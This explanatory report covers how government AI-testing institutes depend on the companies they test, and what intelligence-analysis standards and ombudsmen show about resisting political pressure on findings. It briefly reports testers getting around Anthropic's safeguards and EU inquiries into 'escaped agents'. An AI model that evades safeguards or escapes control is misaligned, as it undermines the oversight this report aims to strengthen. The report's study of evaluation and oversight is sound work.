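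Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators would not have helped, because the conflict was Musk's. An evaluator with no xAI shares or history at the company would have faced the same pressure. The obvious remedy was to keep Musk out of decisions about the institute. Announcing the agreement would also have helped, since outsiders would have known to watch how the institute treated Grok and how Musk's team treated the institute.

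The institute escaped the worst of the cuts. Axios credited pushback from Congress, the staff's technical skills and general support from the technology industry. Some industry watchers and former officials thought the xAI agreement was a good sign for the institute's survival. They may have been right, but an agency that survives partly because the companies it tests speak up for it has a reason to keep them happy. This dependence is harder to regulate than shareholdings, since companies are free to tell Congress they value an agency's work.

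When CAISI announced its May 2026 agreement with xAI, Axios reported it as new and did not mention the earlier one.

### Are the tests good because the companies help?

Companies and institutes argue, with some good evidence, that close cooperation finds flaws that a distant evaluator would miss. In 2025 the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. The AI Security Institute said the testers' access included non-public tools and details of the safeguards. CyberScoop reported that the testers found a way around Anthropic's safeguards so serious that the company restructured the whole system instead of patching it. Anthropic concluded that deeper access could help government testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities.

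This evidence comes mostly from the companies and institutes themselves, but a company has little reason to invent a severe flaw in its own product. It shows that access helps evaluators find weaknesses a company wants to fix. It is weaker evidence about findings the company would prefer to keep private, such as evidence that a model is too dangerous to release. The August report on Mythos 5 is a better test, and UK AISI published it.

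Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* warns that a proposed working group of officials and industry representatives "risks formalizing collaboration with the very companies being evaluated." The research organization wanted independent researchers and affected communities to take part too. Outsiders could question which tests are chosen and how the results are interpreted, but they could not replace a company engineer who knows how a safeguard works. An institute can accept that engineer's help without giving the company any say over the conclusion.

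### What the EU can demand

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model only when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or when it needs to investigate a large-scale risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can then require the company to give access by a deadline.

Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission can demand much of what UK AISI has to ask for, including a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and the same level of access as the company's own employees. The company must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can order it to switch off any logging that would track the tests.

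So far, the AI Office has publicly used only its power to request information, and no public account describes a compulsory evaluation of a model. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 1 September it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the Office judged the documents they had volunteered about escaped agents insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more. An open letter summarized in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) urged the EU to move from information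 requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal.

The European Commission calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Companies may cooperate more readily in dialogue when they know that an order could follow.

Even with compulsory access, the Office would still depend on the companies in other ways. It can order a company to hand over a model, but it would find it much harder to make an engineer share the most effective way to test it. A company that faces a fine also has more reason to have lawyers check every answer. The open letter points out that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. That would take staff, and only 40 of the Office's 140 people worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero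 Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The power may also apply too late in a model's development. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach. If they are right, the Office may have to wait until a model is on the market, while UK AISI can test it earlier if the company agrees. Even after the powers took effect, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, relied on negotiation to get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. It got access in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

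The EU also has not settled how much outside evaluators may publish when they work inside a company with employee-like access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on such "embedded" evaluations. Its questions include when a company may redact or delay a report, whether readers should learn what it removed, and whether evaluators need cooling-off periods.

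## What do the standards for intelligence analysis require, and do they improve the work?

Intelligence agencies faced pressure over their findings long before governments began testing AI models. Since 2007, American agencies have shared written standards called Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The directive requires analysts to describe their sources, explain how sure they are, and keep policy preferences out of their conclusions. A large Canadian study found that intelligence forecasts can be very accurate, but no study has shown that ICD 203 makes them so. The directive also does little to stop a superior from suppressing a report.

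### The Iraq failure and the rules that followed

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. Part of the case rested on an informant code-named Curveball, who had made up his reports. Another part rested on aluminum tubes, which some agencies thought were for enriching uranium and others for rockets. The public heard these claims while the dissents stayed classified, as Curlee recounts in *What They Want to Hear* (2026).

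People still disagree about why the agencies were wrong. Curlee, a former CIA analyst who later worked at the White House under Presidents Biden and Trump, thinks they failed to challenge what the White House wanted to hear. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that it found no evidence of political pressure on the assessments, and blamed poor collection and analysis. Better working methods were the main remedy for the failures the commission described, but if Curlee is right, analysts also needed protection from the people they reported to.

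Three sections of U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004) concern the quality of analysis. Section 1017 promotes alternative analysis, in which people argue for a different explanation of the evidence. Section 1019 requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to put someone in charge of ensuring that finished reports are timely, objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. The current text in U.S. Code's *Assignment of Responsibilities Relating to Analytic Integrity* bars that person from helping to write the reports. Section 1020 created what became the post of analytic ombudsman, who hears analysts' complaints.

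The director's office turned these general duties into ICD 203 in June 2007. CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), the record of a conference for American, British and Australian officials, traces the standards to a set that George H. W. Bush issued in 1976, when he ran the CIA.

In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the government's public dossier on Iraq had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough. The government then appointed a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment to advise on analysts' methods, training and careers. CENTRA Technology reports that a single paragraph defines the job, whereas the United States and Australia passed laws. By 2018 the British office had nevertheless agreed common standards with about a dozen organizations, which together employed roughly 1,200 analysts.

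### Kent, Gates and the distance from policymakers

Sherman Kent, the historian who shaped the CIA's early analysis, held that analysts must keep their distance from policymakers to stay objective. An analyst who helps to design a policy will probably want it to succeed, and may read the evidence too favorably. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the 1980s and later the whole agency, worried more that analysts would be too distant. Analysts who don't know what a president is about to decide may answer the wrong question, or answer the right one too late, and policymakers will stop reading their work.

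Kent and Gates agreed on more than this suggests. Kent also thought that analysts needed guidance from the people they served, and Gates did not want analysts to recommend policies. They differed over which danger was greater. Gates's own career shows how hard the question is to settle. At his confirmation hearings in 1991, former colleagues accused him of slanting reports on the Soviet Union to suit the Reagan administration, which he denied. Curlee cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who observed that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of politicization when they simply dislike each other's conclusions.

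ICD 203 doesn't settle the dispute, because it regulates what analysts write, not how closely they work with policymakers. It requires them to be independent of political considerations, as Kent wanted, and to keep track of their customers' activities and priorities, as Gates wanted.

### The five standards and the nine

*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) as ICD 203, lists five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine further standards of "tradecraft," or working methods.

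Suppose an analyst has to judge whether a foreign government will soon test a long-range missile. To be objective, she has to take seriously a new report that contradicts what she wrote last month. To be independent, she has to reach the same conclusion whether the president wants to negotiate with that government or impose sanctions on it. Her report is timely if it arrives before the president meets the country's leader. And she can't leave out an intercepted message just because the satellite photographs alone support a simpler conclusion.

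The nine tradecraft standards are more specific. The examples here continue the invented missile case.

| Tradecraft standard | What the analyst might write or do |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources and methods | "Our main source left the missile program two years ago and is seeking asylum." |
| Express and explain uncertainty | "A test by October is likely. Clouds have hidden the site since March, so our information is incomplete." |
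| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | "Photographs show tanker trucks. We assume they carry missile fuel; if not, a test is less likely." |
| Analyze alternatives | "The activity could be a bluff before trade talks. Clearing nearby villages would point to a real test." |
| Be relevant to the customer and address implications | "This missile could reach American bases in the Pacific." |
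| Argue clearly and logically | Open with the main judgment, and mention the leader's public promise not to test. |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | "In January we judged a test unlikely. The trucks arrived in May." |
| Make accurate judgments | Write "a test by October is likely," not "tensions may rise." |
| Use visual information where it helps | Add a map of the missile's range. |

The accuracy standard bars analysts from avoiding a difficult judgment because they might be wrong. It also says they should state likelihood, timing and outcome clearly enough for someone to check later. A clear finding is also harder to misuse, since an official can quote a vague one, such as "tensions may rise", in support of almost any policy.

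The visual standard is the newest. It dates from 2014, when President Obama had begun receiving his intelligence briefings on an iPad, according to CENTRA Technology.

Most of the nine standards use the word "should." The few instructions in them that use "must" concern how analysts word probabilities.

### Words for probability

In 1951, Kent learned how differently people can interpret such words. He and his colleagues had all agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility," but when he asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent. Ten years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chances of the planned invasion of Cuba at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success." The officer who wrote that phrase said he had expected people to understand it as "not too good," but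 Kennedy took it as encouragement.

ICD 203 gives analysts two sets of seven terms and ties each term to a range of probabilities. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment has a similar scale, called the probability yardstick.

| ICD 203 terms | ICD 203 range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | remote chance | 0–5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
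| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | 55–75% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95–100% |

Unlike the American scale, the British one has gaps between its ranges, so a British analyst who thinks an event has a 22 percent chance has to adjust the estimate up or down to find a word for it. The scales also differ near the middle. An American analyst would call an event with a 40 percent chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it "a realistic possibility", and few readers would guess that the two terms can refer to the same probability.

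ICD 203 also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for the judgment is. Someone who has examined a coin and found nothing wrong with it can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent, while someone who has never seen the coin might give the same figure with low confidence. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader who sees "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily confuse the two and conclude that an attack is nearly impossible, when the analyst may have meant a 40 percent chance.

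Readers often misinterpret the scale. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser, Wills and colleagues (2019) tested ICD 203's terms in an online experiment with 924 people. Readers who saw only the words gave numbers that matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time on average. When the range followed the word in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)," the figure rose to 66 percent, so about a third of the interpretations were still wrong. Offering the ranges in a separate window or a pop-up note made little difference. ICD 203 requires the words but does not require analysts to print the numbers beside them, which was the only format that clearly helped.

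Trained readers also have trouble interpreting the probabilities in intelligence reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* describes research that compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the agencies. Analysts had to read the reports and estimate what probabilities the writers had in mind. The analysts' estimates correlated strongly with their own opinions about the events, so they may have been reading their own views into the text. If so, a minister who wants reassurance could find it in an honest report without asking anyone to change it.

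### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

Agencies rarely measure the accuracy of their own forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) was able to do so because one Canadian unit had recorded the likelihoods in its forecasts as numbers. The unit's 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. From March 2005 to December 2011, they rated likelihood from 0 to 10 in internal versions of their reports, so that "very unlikely" might be 1 and "almost certain" 9. They left the numbers out of the finished reports. Two experts from outside the unit later determined what had happened in each case, and they agreed on 90 percent of a sample of 50 forecasts that both checked.

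In 94 percent of the 1,514 forecasts, the analysts had given more than a 50 percent chance to an event that happened, or 50 percent or less to one that did not. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which takes the analyst's degree of certainty into account. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074, compared with the 0.25 that someone would average by answering 50 percent every time.

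The analysts' main fault was excessive caution. Events they gave a 75 percent chance tended to happen more often than that. Mandel and Barnes found that moving such forecasts up to 90 percent, with similar changes along the rest of the scale, cut the typical gap between forecast and reality from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The analysts were most cautious on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

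Vague wording kept some forecasts out of the study. About 16 percent had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might," and for about a fifth of the rest, nobody could say clearly whether the event had occurred. Excluding either group does not seem to have made the forecasts look much more accurate than they were. When the researchers counted each "could" or "might" forecast as a 50 percent guess, the average score rose only to 0.097.

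Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the results would hold for intelligence analysis in general. The Canadian forecasts mostly looked less than a year ahead, and more than half earned a nearly perfect score, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Experts had rated each question's difficulty, but only after the outcome was known. Tetlock and Mellers compared the problem to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it seldom changes, and in St. Louis, where it often does. They also noted that the Brier score ignores how serious the consequences of a mistake are, so an analyst who was wrong about the start of a world war could still have an excellent score if all their other forecasts were right.

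In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes collected 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 whose verbal probabilities they could translate into numbers. They found that the analysts were again very accurate but too cautious, and they found no support for the objection that easy topics explained the result.

This evidence reveals little about political pressure. If a minister had made the Canadian unit reverse ten forecasts, each from certainty about the right answer to certainty about the wrong one, the average score would have worsened from 0.074 to about 0.081, which is still very good. A forecast that a manager struck out at an early stage would not have appeared in the data. The study also scored only forecasts, and its main analysis included just 39 percent of the unit's 3,881 judgments. Some of the judgments that leaders have fought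 over hardest were about the present rather than the future, such as whether Iraq had chemical weapons in 2002.

### Do the standards make analysis better?

The Canadian studies do not test ICD 203, because the unit used its own scale and was not subject to an American directive. A proper test would compare similar analysts working with and without the standards, and no published study seems to have done this. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that prominent insiders built the profession's methods on common sense and never tested them systematically. They suspect that some accepted practices make analysis worse.

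One such practice is analysis of competing hypotheses, a structured procedure in which analysts list the possible explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. It is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. But *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports that earlier experiments found little sign of this bias in British analysts, some of whom used more sophisticated reasoning than the procedure calls for. ICD 203 requires analysts to consider alternatives but doesn't prescribe this procedure, so the finding counts against a popular way of meeting the standard, not the standard itself.

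Other methods have better support. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone, Atanasov and colleagues, 2015) reports on a two-year tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. Training in probability and work in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons both predicted greater accuracy. The organizers could assign people to these conditions at random, so the gains probably didn't come just from better forecasters choosing to train. ICD 203 also requires annual training, but in the standards themselves, which differs from practice in estimating probabilities and learning how the events turned out.

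Some analysts and managers at CENTRA Technology's conference feared that the standards had become a box-checking exercise or got in the way of critical thinking, and they noted that managers often reward the number of reports over their quality. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* also notes that reviewers working alone tend to disagree when they apply the standards to the same report.

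Whether or not the standards make analysis more accurate, they have the more modest benefit of making some departures from them easy to see. In July 2026 the White House released a three-page CIA note in support of President Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. According to Curlee, it had no date, no serial number, no named office, no description of its sources and none of the usual language about probability. A note on Venezuela in the same release, from the CIA's analysis directorate, had all of these. A reader who knew the standards but nothing about China could tell which of the two had been through normal analysis.

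### What a superior can still do

The main limit of ICD 203, in Curlee's words, is that its rules "bind the analyst, but not the leadership that buries the work." Agency heads must ensure that the reports their agencies produce and disseminate meet the standards, but analysts have no right to have a report disseminated. The timeliness standard comes closest to such a right, because it requires analysis to reach customers in time for them to act. But it carries no penalty, and a director who shelves a report can always say it was not ready.

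In Baghdad in March 2005, two years before ICD 203 existed, an American general who was about to brief the president sat down at Curlee's laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print what was left. She printed it. The result would have been misleading by the standards of ICD 203, but the directive wouldn't have given her any power over the general.

In 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, concluded that Venezuela's government had not sent the gang Tren de Aragua to the United States, which undercut the administration's legal case for deportations. Curlee, who had commissioned the assessment from inside the White House, writes that an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, asked the council's acting head to "rethink" it, and he refused. Gabbard removed him. The standards may have helped him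 defend the finding, but they did not prevent his removal.

Leaders can also use the standards against analysts. CIA director John Ratcliffe withdrew 19 finished reports, on subjects that included white-nationalist terrorism and women's reproductive health, saying they had failed to meet standards of objectivity. Curlee, a strong critic of the administration, says Ratcliffe offered no evidence. The administration says it is restoring objectivity and ending the political use of intelligence. Some of the reports may have been poor, but without a published explanation for each one, outsiders cannot tell whether they were withdrawn for their quality or for political reasons.

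The same gap would matter for an AI evaluator. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Standards for writing good findings would not have prevented this, because the officials did not need to change a finding.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

There is no sign that anyone revised ICD 203 in 2025 or 2026. The last known changes date from June 2023. A July 2026 copy of the Federation of American Scientists' list of directives includes 2025 amendments to other directives but none to ICD 203. That is weak evidence, because the list also omits the earlier amendments to ICD 203. But a Senate committee treated the directive as current in August 2026.

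U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires a yearly survey of intelligence staff about analytic objectivity. The director's office has run such a survey since 2007 and can no longer choose to drop it. For two years, five agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, must also ask the staff who produce their reports whether they see bias or politicization and whether they reported it. Training on ICD 203 must now be a separate course that covers how to report such problems.

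The same law requires the director's annual report on complaints to list every intelligence product that analysts complained about. Previously, the report gave only the number and themes of the complaints. Congressional committees can now use the list to ask for particular products. But the requirement for the report itself expires in December 2027, and the law also repealed the director's yearly briefing to Congress on the reviews of finished analysis, as the U.S. Code shows.

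Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would make a bigger change by writing most of ICD 203 into statute and turning its many uses of "should" into "shall." A director could then add to the standards but not contradict them. The bill had gone no further than a committee recommendation when the committee published its report on 5 August. A House committee had passed its own version of the annual intelligence bill in July, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

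The Senate text has some gaps. It refers to ICD 203 for the likelihood terms without repeating the percentages, so a director could perhaps still redefine "likely." It would require longer reports to include a section explaining their methods, but would exempt reports for the President's Daily Brief, which are the most likely to reach the president. Section 603 also doesn't address superiors who withdraw reports. Curlee wants Congress to require a written reason for every withdrawal or substantive revision, notice to the intelligence committees, and a record of any dissent, so that directors could still overrule their analysts but not in secret.

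## What can an analytic ombudsman do against political pressure?

An analyst who believes that a superior is distorting a finding can take the matter to an analytic ombudsman. The ombudsman can investigate in confidence and recommend a remedy, but cannot change a report, publish one or save anyone's job. In a dispute over reports about the 2020 election, the American ombudsman told the Director of National Intelligence that he and other leaders had violated the law on analytic objectivity. The director let the findings go to Congress unchanged, but by then the election had been over for two months.

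### The powers of the office

The Director of National Intelligence appoints the ombudsman, who works in the director's office. Under ICD 203, which the office publishes, the ombudsman is the director's principal adviser on objectivity and may hold no other post there. But the ombudsman reports to one of the director's deputies, who also runs the reviews of finished analysis across the agencies. An ombudsman who thought those reviews had missed something would have to criticize a program run by their own supervisor.

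Analysts in the director's office can go straight to the ombudsman. Analysts at other agencies, such as the CIA, must first use their own agency's procedures, and each agency head must name someone to handle such complaints. These analysts can go to the director's ombudsman once they have exhausted those procedures, or if they believe their complaint would not be kept confidential. An analyst who merely expects the agency to side with the boss must still use its procedures first.

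The directive requires the ombudsman to work confidentially so that analysts can speak without fear of reprisal. The exceptions are "significant misconduct," violations of law or ethics, and cases where the law forbids confidentiality. Serious political pressure may itself break the law, so analysts with the gravest complaints have the least assurance of confidentiality.

The ombudsman can advise analysts, arbitrate disputes, make recommendations and open inquiries. The directive does not list the power to overrule a manager, compel testimony or order the release of a report.

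### Central Command and the Islamic State

In August 2014, two months after the Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, the United States began bombing the group. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, had an intelligence directorate of roughly 1,100 people. In May 2015 two complainants alleged that the directorate's senior officials were making the war look more successful than it was. One wrote of a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces were doing well and the Islamic State was struggling. Other analysts said bad news needed more sources than good news to appear in a report. The officials denied this and said they were enforcing higher standards of sourcing and writing.

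The DoD Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) rejects the charge of falsification. The investigators did not find enough evidence that the officials had meant to distort the intelligence reports, or that their edits had systematically distorted them. A team of more than 30 people interviewed 120 witnesses, searched more than 17 million files, and compared 3,443 versions of 140 randomly chosen reports to see in which direction the edits had shifted them.

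They did find "some basis" for the analysts' suspicions. Some officials in other agencies thought Central Command's reports were generally more positive than their own, though still within reasonable bounds. The head of the directorate preferred high-confidence judgments and relied heavily on officers in the field, so reports those officers had not confirmed were sometimes left out. Some analysts stopped submitting judgments they thought their leaders would not like. An AI institute could develop the same positive tilt, without any bad intent, if its managers asked for retests only when the first results were alarming.

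The House Joint Task Force (2016), made up of three House members, had been harsher the previous August. It examined four campaigns in Iraq and concluded that the command's reports were consistently more optimistic than those of other agencies, and typically more optimistic than events warranted. It had much less evidence than the inspector general, because the Pentagon had supplied only some of the reports it requested and four analysts had declined interviews. When the inspector general finished, the command's new commander emphasized that the allegations were unsubstantiated, while House committee leaders pointed to the "understandable and widespread perception" of distortion (Government Executive, *Pentagon Watchdog Clears CENTCOM Intel Officers of ‘Cooking the Books’*, 2017).

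Much of this dispute was the kind of problem an ombudsman is meant to catch early. Leaders changed reports and reorganized teams without explaining why, and analysts assumed bad motives. The head of the command's intelligence center said he had warned two of the senior officials eight to ten times that analysts suspected a story was being imposed on them. The DoD Inspector General criticized those officials for failing to act on such warnings.

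But many analysts did not seek help from anyone. In a 2015 survey, 41 percent of the Central Command staff who answered the question said that someone had tried to distort or suppress their analysis, compared with 15 percent across the intelligence agencies. Among those who reported an attempt, 42 percent at Central Command had sought help, compared with 67 percent across the agencies. These figures are rough because the 41 percent were only 45 people and the survey was voluntary. Still, the DoD Inspector General thought the Defense Intelligence Agency, which employed most of the analysts, should explain to newcomers what its ombudsman did. In a later evaluation, the Inspector General urged five other military commands to do the same.

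The Daily Beast's *Whistleblowers Warned Top Spy About Skewed ISIS Intel* revealed that the survey complaints also reached the office of the Director of National Intelligence. Sources cited in the Washington Free Beacon's *Analysts Made Complaints to Intelligence Chief About Skewed ISIS Intel* said that the office chose not to investigate them. The Pentagon's inspector general was already investigating when the survey results came in.

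### Russia, China and the 2020 election

The ombudsman's inquiry into election intelligence began with complaints from analysts. They had asked their own managers for help, mostly without success, and then went to the ombudsmen of three agencies, who took the complaints to Barry Zulauf, the ombudsman at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders also asked for a review in October 2020, and Zulauf sent them his report (ODNI, 2021) on 6 January 2021.

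Analysts who covered Russia told Zulauf that managers were slowing their work or were reluctant to show it to policymakers who disliked it. In one case, agencies had broadly agreed on a draft memo about election threats, but it came back with a new opening about what they did not know. The official who wrote the opening said that explaining the gaps was good practice. Richard Grenell, then the acting director, held the memo for weeks, and Zulauf found that its editing appeared to be politically motivated. When the memo came out in May 2020, it no longer matched what the agencies were saying elsewhere.

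Zulauf found a different problem among analysts covering China. They seemed reluctant to put their work forward because they tended to disagree with the Trump administration's policies and did not want to support them. He judged that this would violate the standard of political independence. CIA managers also pressed officials on the National Intelligence Council to stop supporting a memo that offered a different view of China's activities. Some of those officials were on loan from the CIA and would eventually have to return. Zulauf concluded that there had been politicization "from above and below."

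The trouble was partly technical, because the Russia and China analysts used "influence" and "interference" differently. As a result, their reports differed greatly in tone even when the activities looked similar to policymakers, who noticed and asked hard questions. Zulauf thought some of the edits that followed were probably justified, but leaders did not always explain them.

Little of this was visible in the finished reports. Standards staff in the director's office checked those published from January to October 2020 and found no sign of politicization. Zulauf found it in emails, drafts and interviews.

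He also could not establish where the pressure came from. He did not interview Grenell or the aides who had left with him, because they were no longer under the ombudsman's authority, and he interviewed nobody outside the intelligence agencies. Nobody admitted to writing a set of talking points from March 2020 that he considered the worst attempt at politicization.

Zulauf (2021), in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, recalls sitting across from the director, John Ratcliffe, with a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Ratcliffe instead accepted the inquiry's recommendations. Some of the findings supported him, which may have helped. He had long argued that analysts were playing down China, and the day after Zulauf's letter on the inquiry, he issued his own statement about "undue pressure" on those who disagreed with the majority, according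 to The Washington Times (2021).

Newspapers split the findings in a similar way. The New York Times said in its headline that the Trump administration had politicized intelligence, while the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies* focused on the analysts. The minority view on China eventually became public. ODNI's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), which the next director declassified that March, includes one senior officer's judgment that China had taken some steps to undermine Trump's reelection.

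### The Tren de Aragua dismissals

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy after the council's finding on Venezuela and the gang Tren de Aragua. The administration said it wanted to restore objectivity and end the "weaponization" of intelligence. Critics, including Curlee, say the two lost their jobs because the White House wanted a different finding.

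The order of events supports the critics, since the acting chair had already refused to "rethink" the finding. Gabbard may still have sincerely thought the council was biased. Before anyone lost a job, an ombudsman could have tested that belief by comparing the drafts with the evidence and interviewing the analysts. Such an inquiry would have helped Gabbard if she was right.

Curlee does not mention the ombudsman in her account of the episode, though somebody may have complained in confidence. Either way, the ombudsman had no power to stop or reverse the dismissals.

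### Which kinds of politicization can an ombudsman detect?

The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in his book *Fixing the Facts* that politicization usually starts outside the intelligence agencies. A leader oversells a policy to the public and then needs the analysis to match those claims. Curlee takes up this idea and distinguishes four forms of the resulting pressure.

| Type | Curlee's example | What an ombudsman could find |
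|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation: a superior demands a different conclusion or installs someone who will supply it | In 1967 General William Westmoreland lowered estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam over a CIA analyst's objections | Drafts and messages showing who changed what |
| Indirect politicization: leaders signal the answer they want through the questions they ask and the people they admit | The Nixon and Ford administrations pressed for harsher estimates of Soviet weapons | A pattern across many complaints, but seldom proof |
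| Cherry-picking: leaders ignore the finished analysis and use only the reports that suit them | Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon office took raw reports to senior officials outside the normal channels | A gap between public statements and the agencies' agreed view |
| Retaliation: leaders punish people for unwelcome conclusions | In August 2025 Gabbard publicly revoked 37 security clearances | The effect on staff, since the punishment is often public already |

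Direct manipulation is the easiest form of politicization to detect and, Curlee suspects, perhaps the rarest. Indirect politicization is much harder to detect. At Central Command, the inspector general's team of more than 30 searched about two million emails before concluding that the officials had not intentionally or systematically distorted the reports. An ombudsman with one deputy would struggle to establish or rule out pressure on that scale. In the election inquiry, no official in the director's office told Zulauf that anyone had described the edits in explicitly political terms. Leaders there said they were trying to deliver intelligence in a form the administration would read. But Zulauf and the ombudsmen of the CIA and the NSA reported that analysts widely believed managers had delayed or distorted the work for political reasons or for fear of policymakers' reactions.

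An ombudsman can detect cherry-picking if the leaders speak publicly. Zulauf did so by comparing the March 2020 talking points with the agencies' agreed position. If the leaders use the selected reports only in private meetings, the analysts may never learn of it and so have no reason to complain.

Retaliation does the most damage to the ombudsman's office, which depends on people coming forward. Fewer will do so after watching colleagues lose their clearances. A year with no complaints could mean either that nobody applied pressure or that people were too afraid to report it.

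If Rovner is right about where the pressure starts, an ombudsman confined to the agencies will mostly see its effects. Zulauf could show that senior intelligence officials had delayed and softened reports and that they felt enormous pressure to satisfy the administration, but he could not question administration officials.

### Proposals to strengthen the office

Curlee calls the present arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator." She wants Congress to give the ombudsman an inspector general's protections, a direct reporting line to the congressional intelligence committees, and a guarantee that no director can remove the ombudsman without advance written notice. She also wants the ombudsman to review any removal of the National Intelligence Council's chair and send the results to the committees.

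Letting the ombudsman report directly to Congress would prevent a director from suppressing a complaint. Zulauf's report reached the Senate partly because senators had asked for it and partly because Ratcliffe did not obstruct it, and a future ombudsman might have neither advantage. But direct reporting would also make the office more useful to politicians looking for ammunition, as the two newspaper headlines of 2021 suggest. If the ombudsman's notes could end up in a hearing, managers might speak less freely, and some analysts who wanted a quiet conversation about an edit might stay away.

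Making the ombudsman more like an inspector general could also slow the office down. The full Central Command investigation was thorough, but it ran from September 2015 to January 2017, which is too long for an analyst worried about tomorrow's briefing. ICD 203 now binds the ombudsman to professional standards that include informality, which would be hard to maintain if every complaint could lead to sworn testimony. One way to limit these problems would be to keep the ombudsman informal and add a right to refer serious cases to an inspector general, who already has the staff and powers to investigate them.

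Requiring notice to Congress before the ombudsman is removed would impose little burden, but it would only give Congress time to object. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A similar rule for the ombudsman would mainly deter a director who feared a fight with Congress.

None of these changes would let the ombudsman restore a deleted finding. That power would make the office a second editor, and analysts who disagreed with its edits would need someone else to complain to.

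### What would a small institute need?

In a directorate of 1,100 people, managers may not be able to tell who complained. An AI evaluation institute has a few dozen to a few hundred staff, and perhaps three of them ran the biology tests on a particular model. If an ombudsman asks why the biology finding changed, the director can guess that one of those three complained. Even an anonymous survey comment about those tests could identify its author.

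An institute of this size should therefore probably share an ombudsman with other scientific agencies. The ombudsman should not report to the institute's director, to the minister or, in the American case, to the White House officials who supervise the center's leaders. Sharing would also justify a full-time post. However, an outsider would know less about AI testing and would need independent technical advice. Access agreements would have to let the ombudsman and the advisers see confidential information about companies' models, or a company could block an inquiry by invoking trade secrets.

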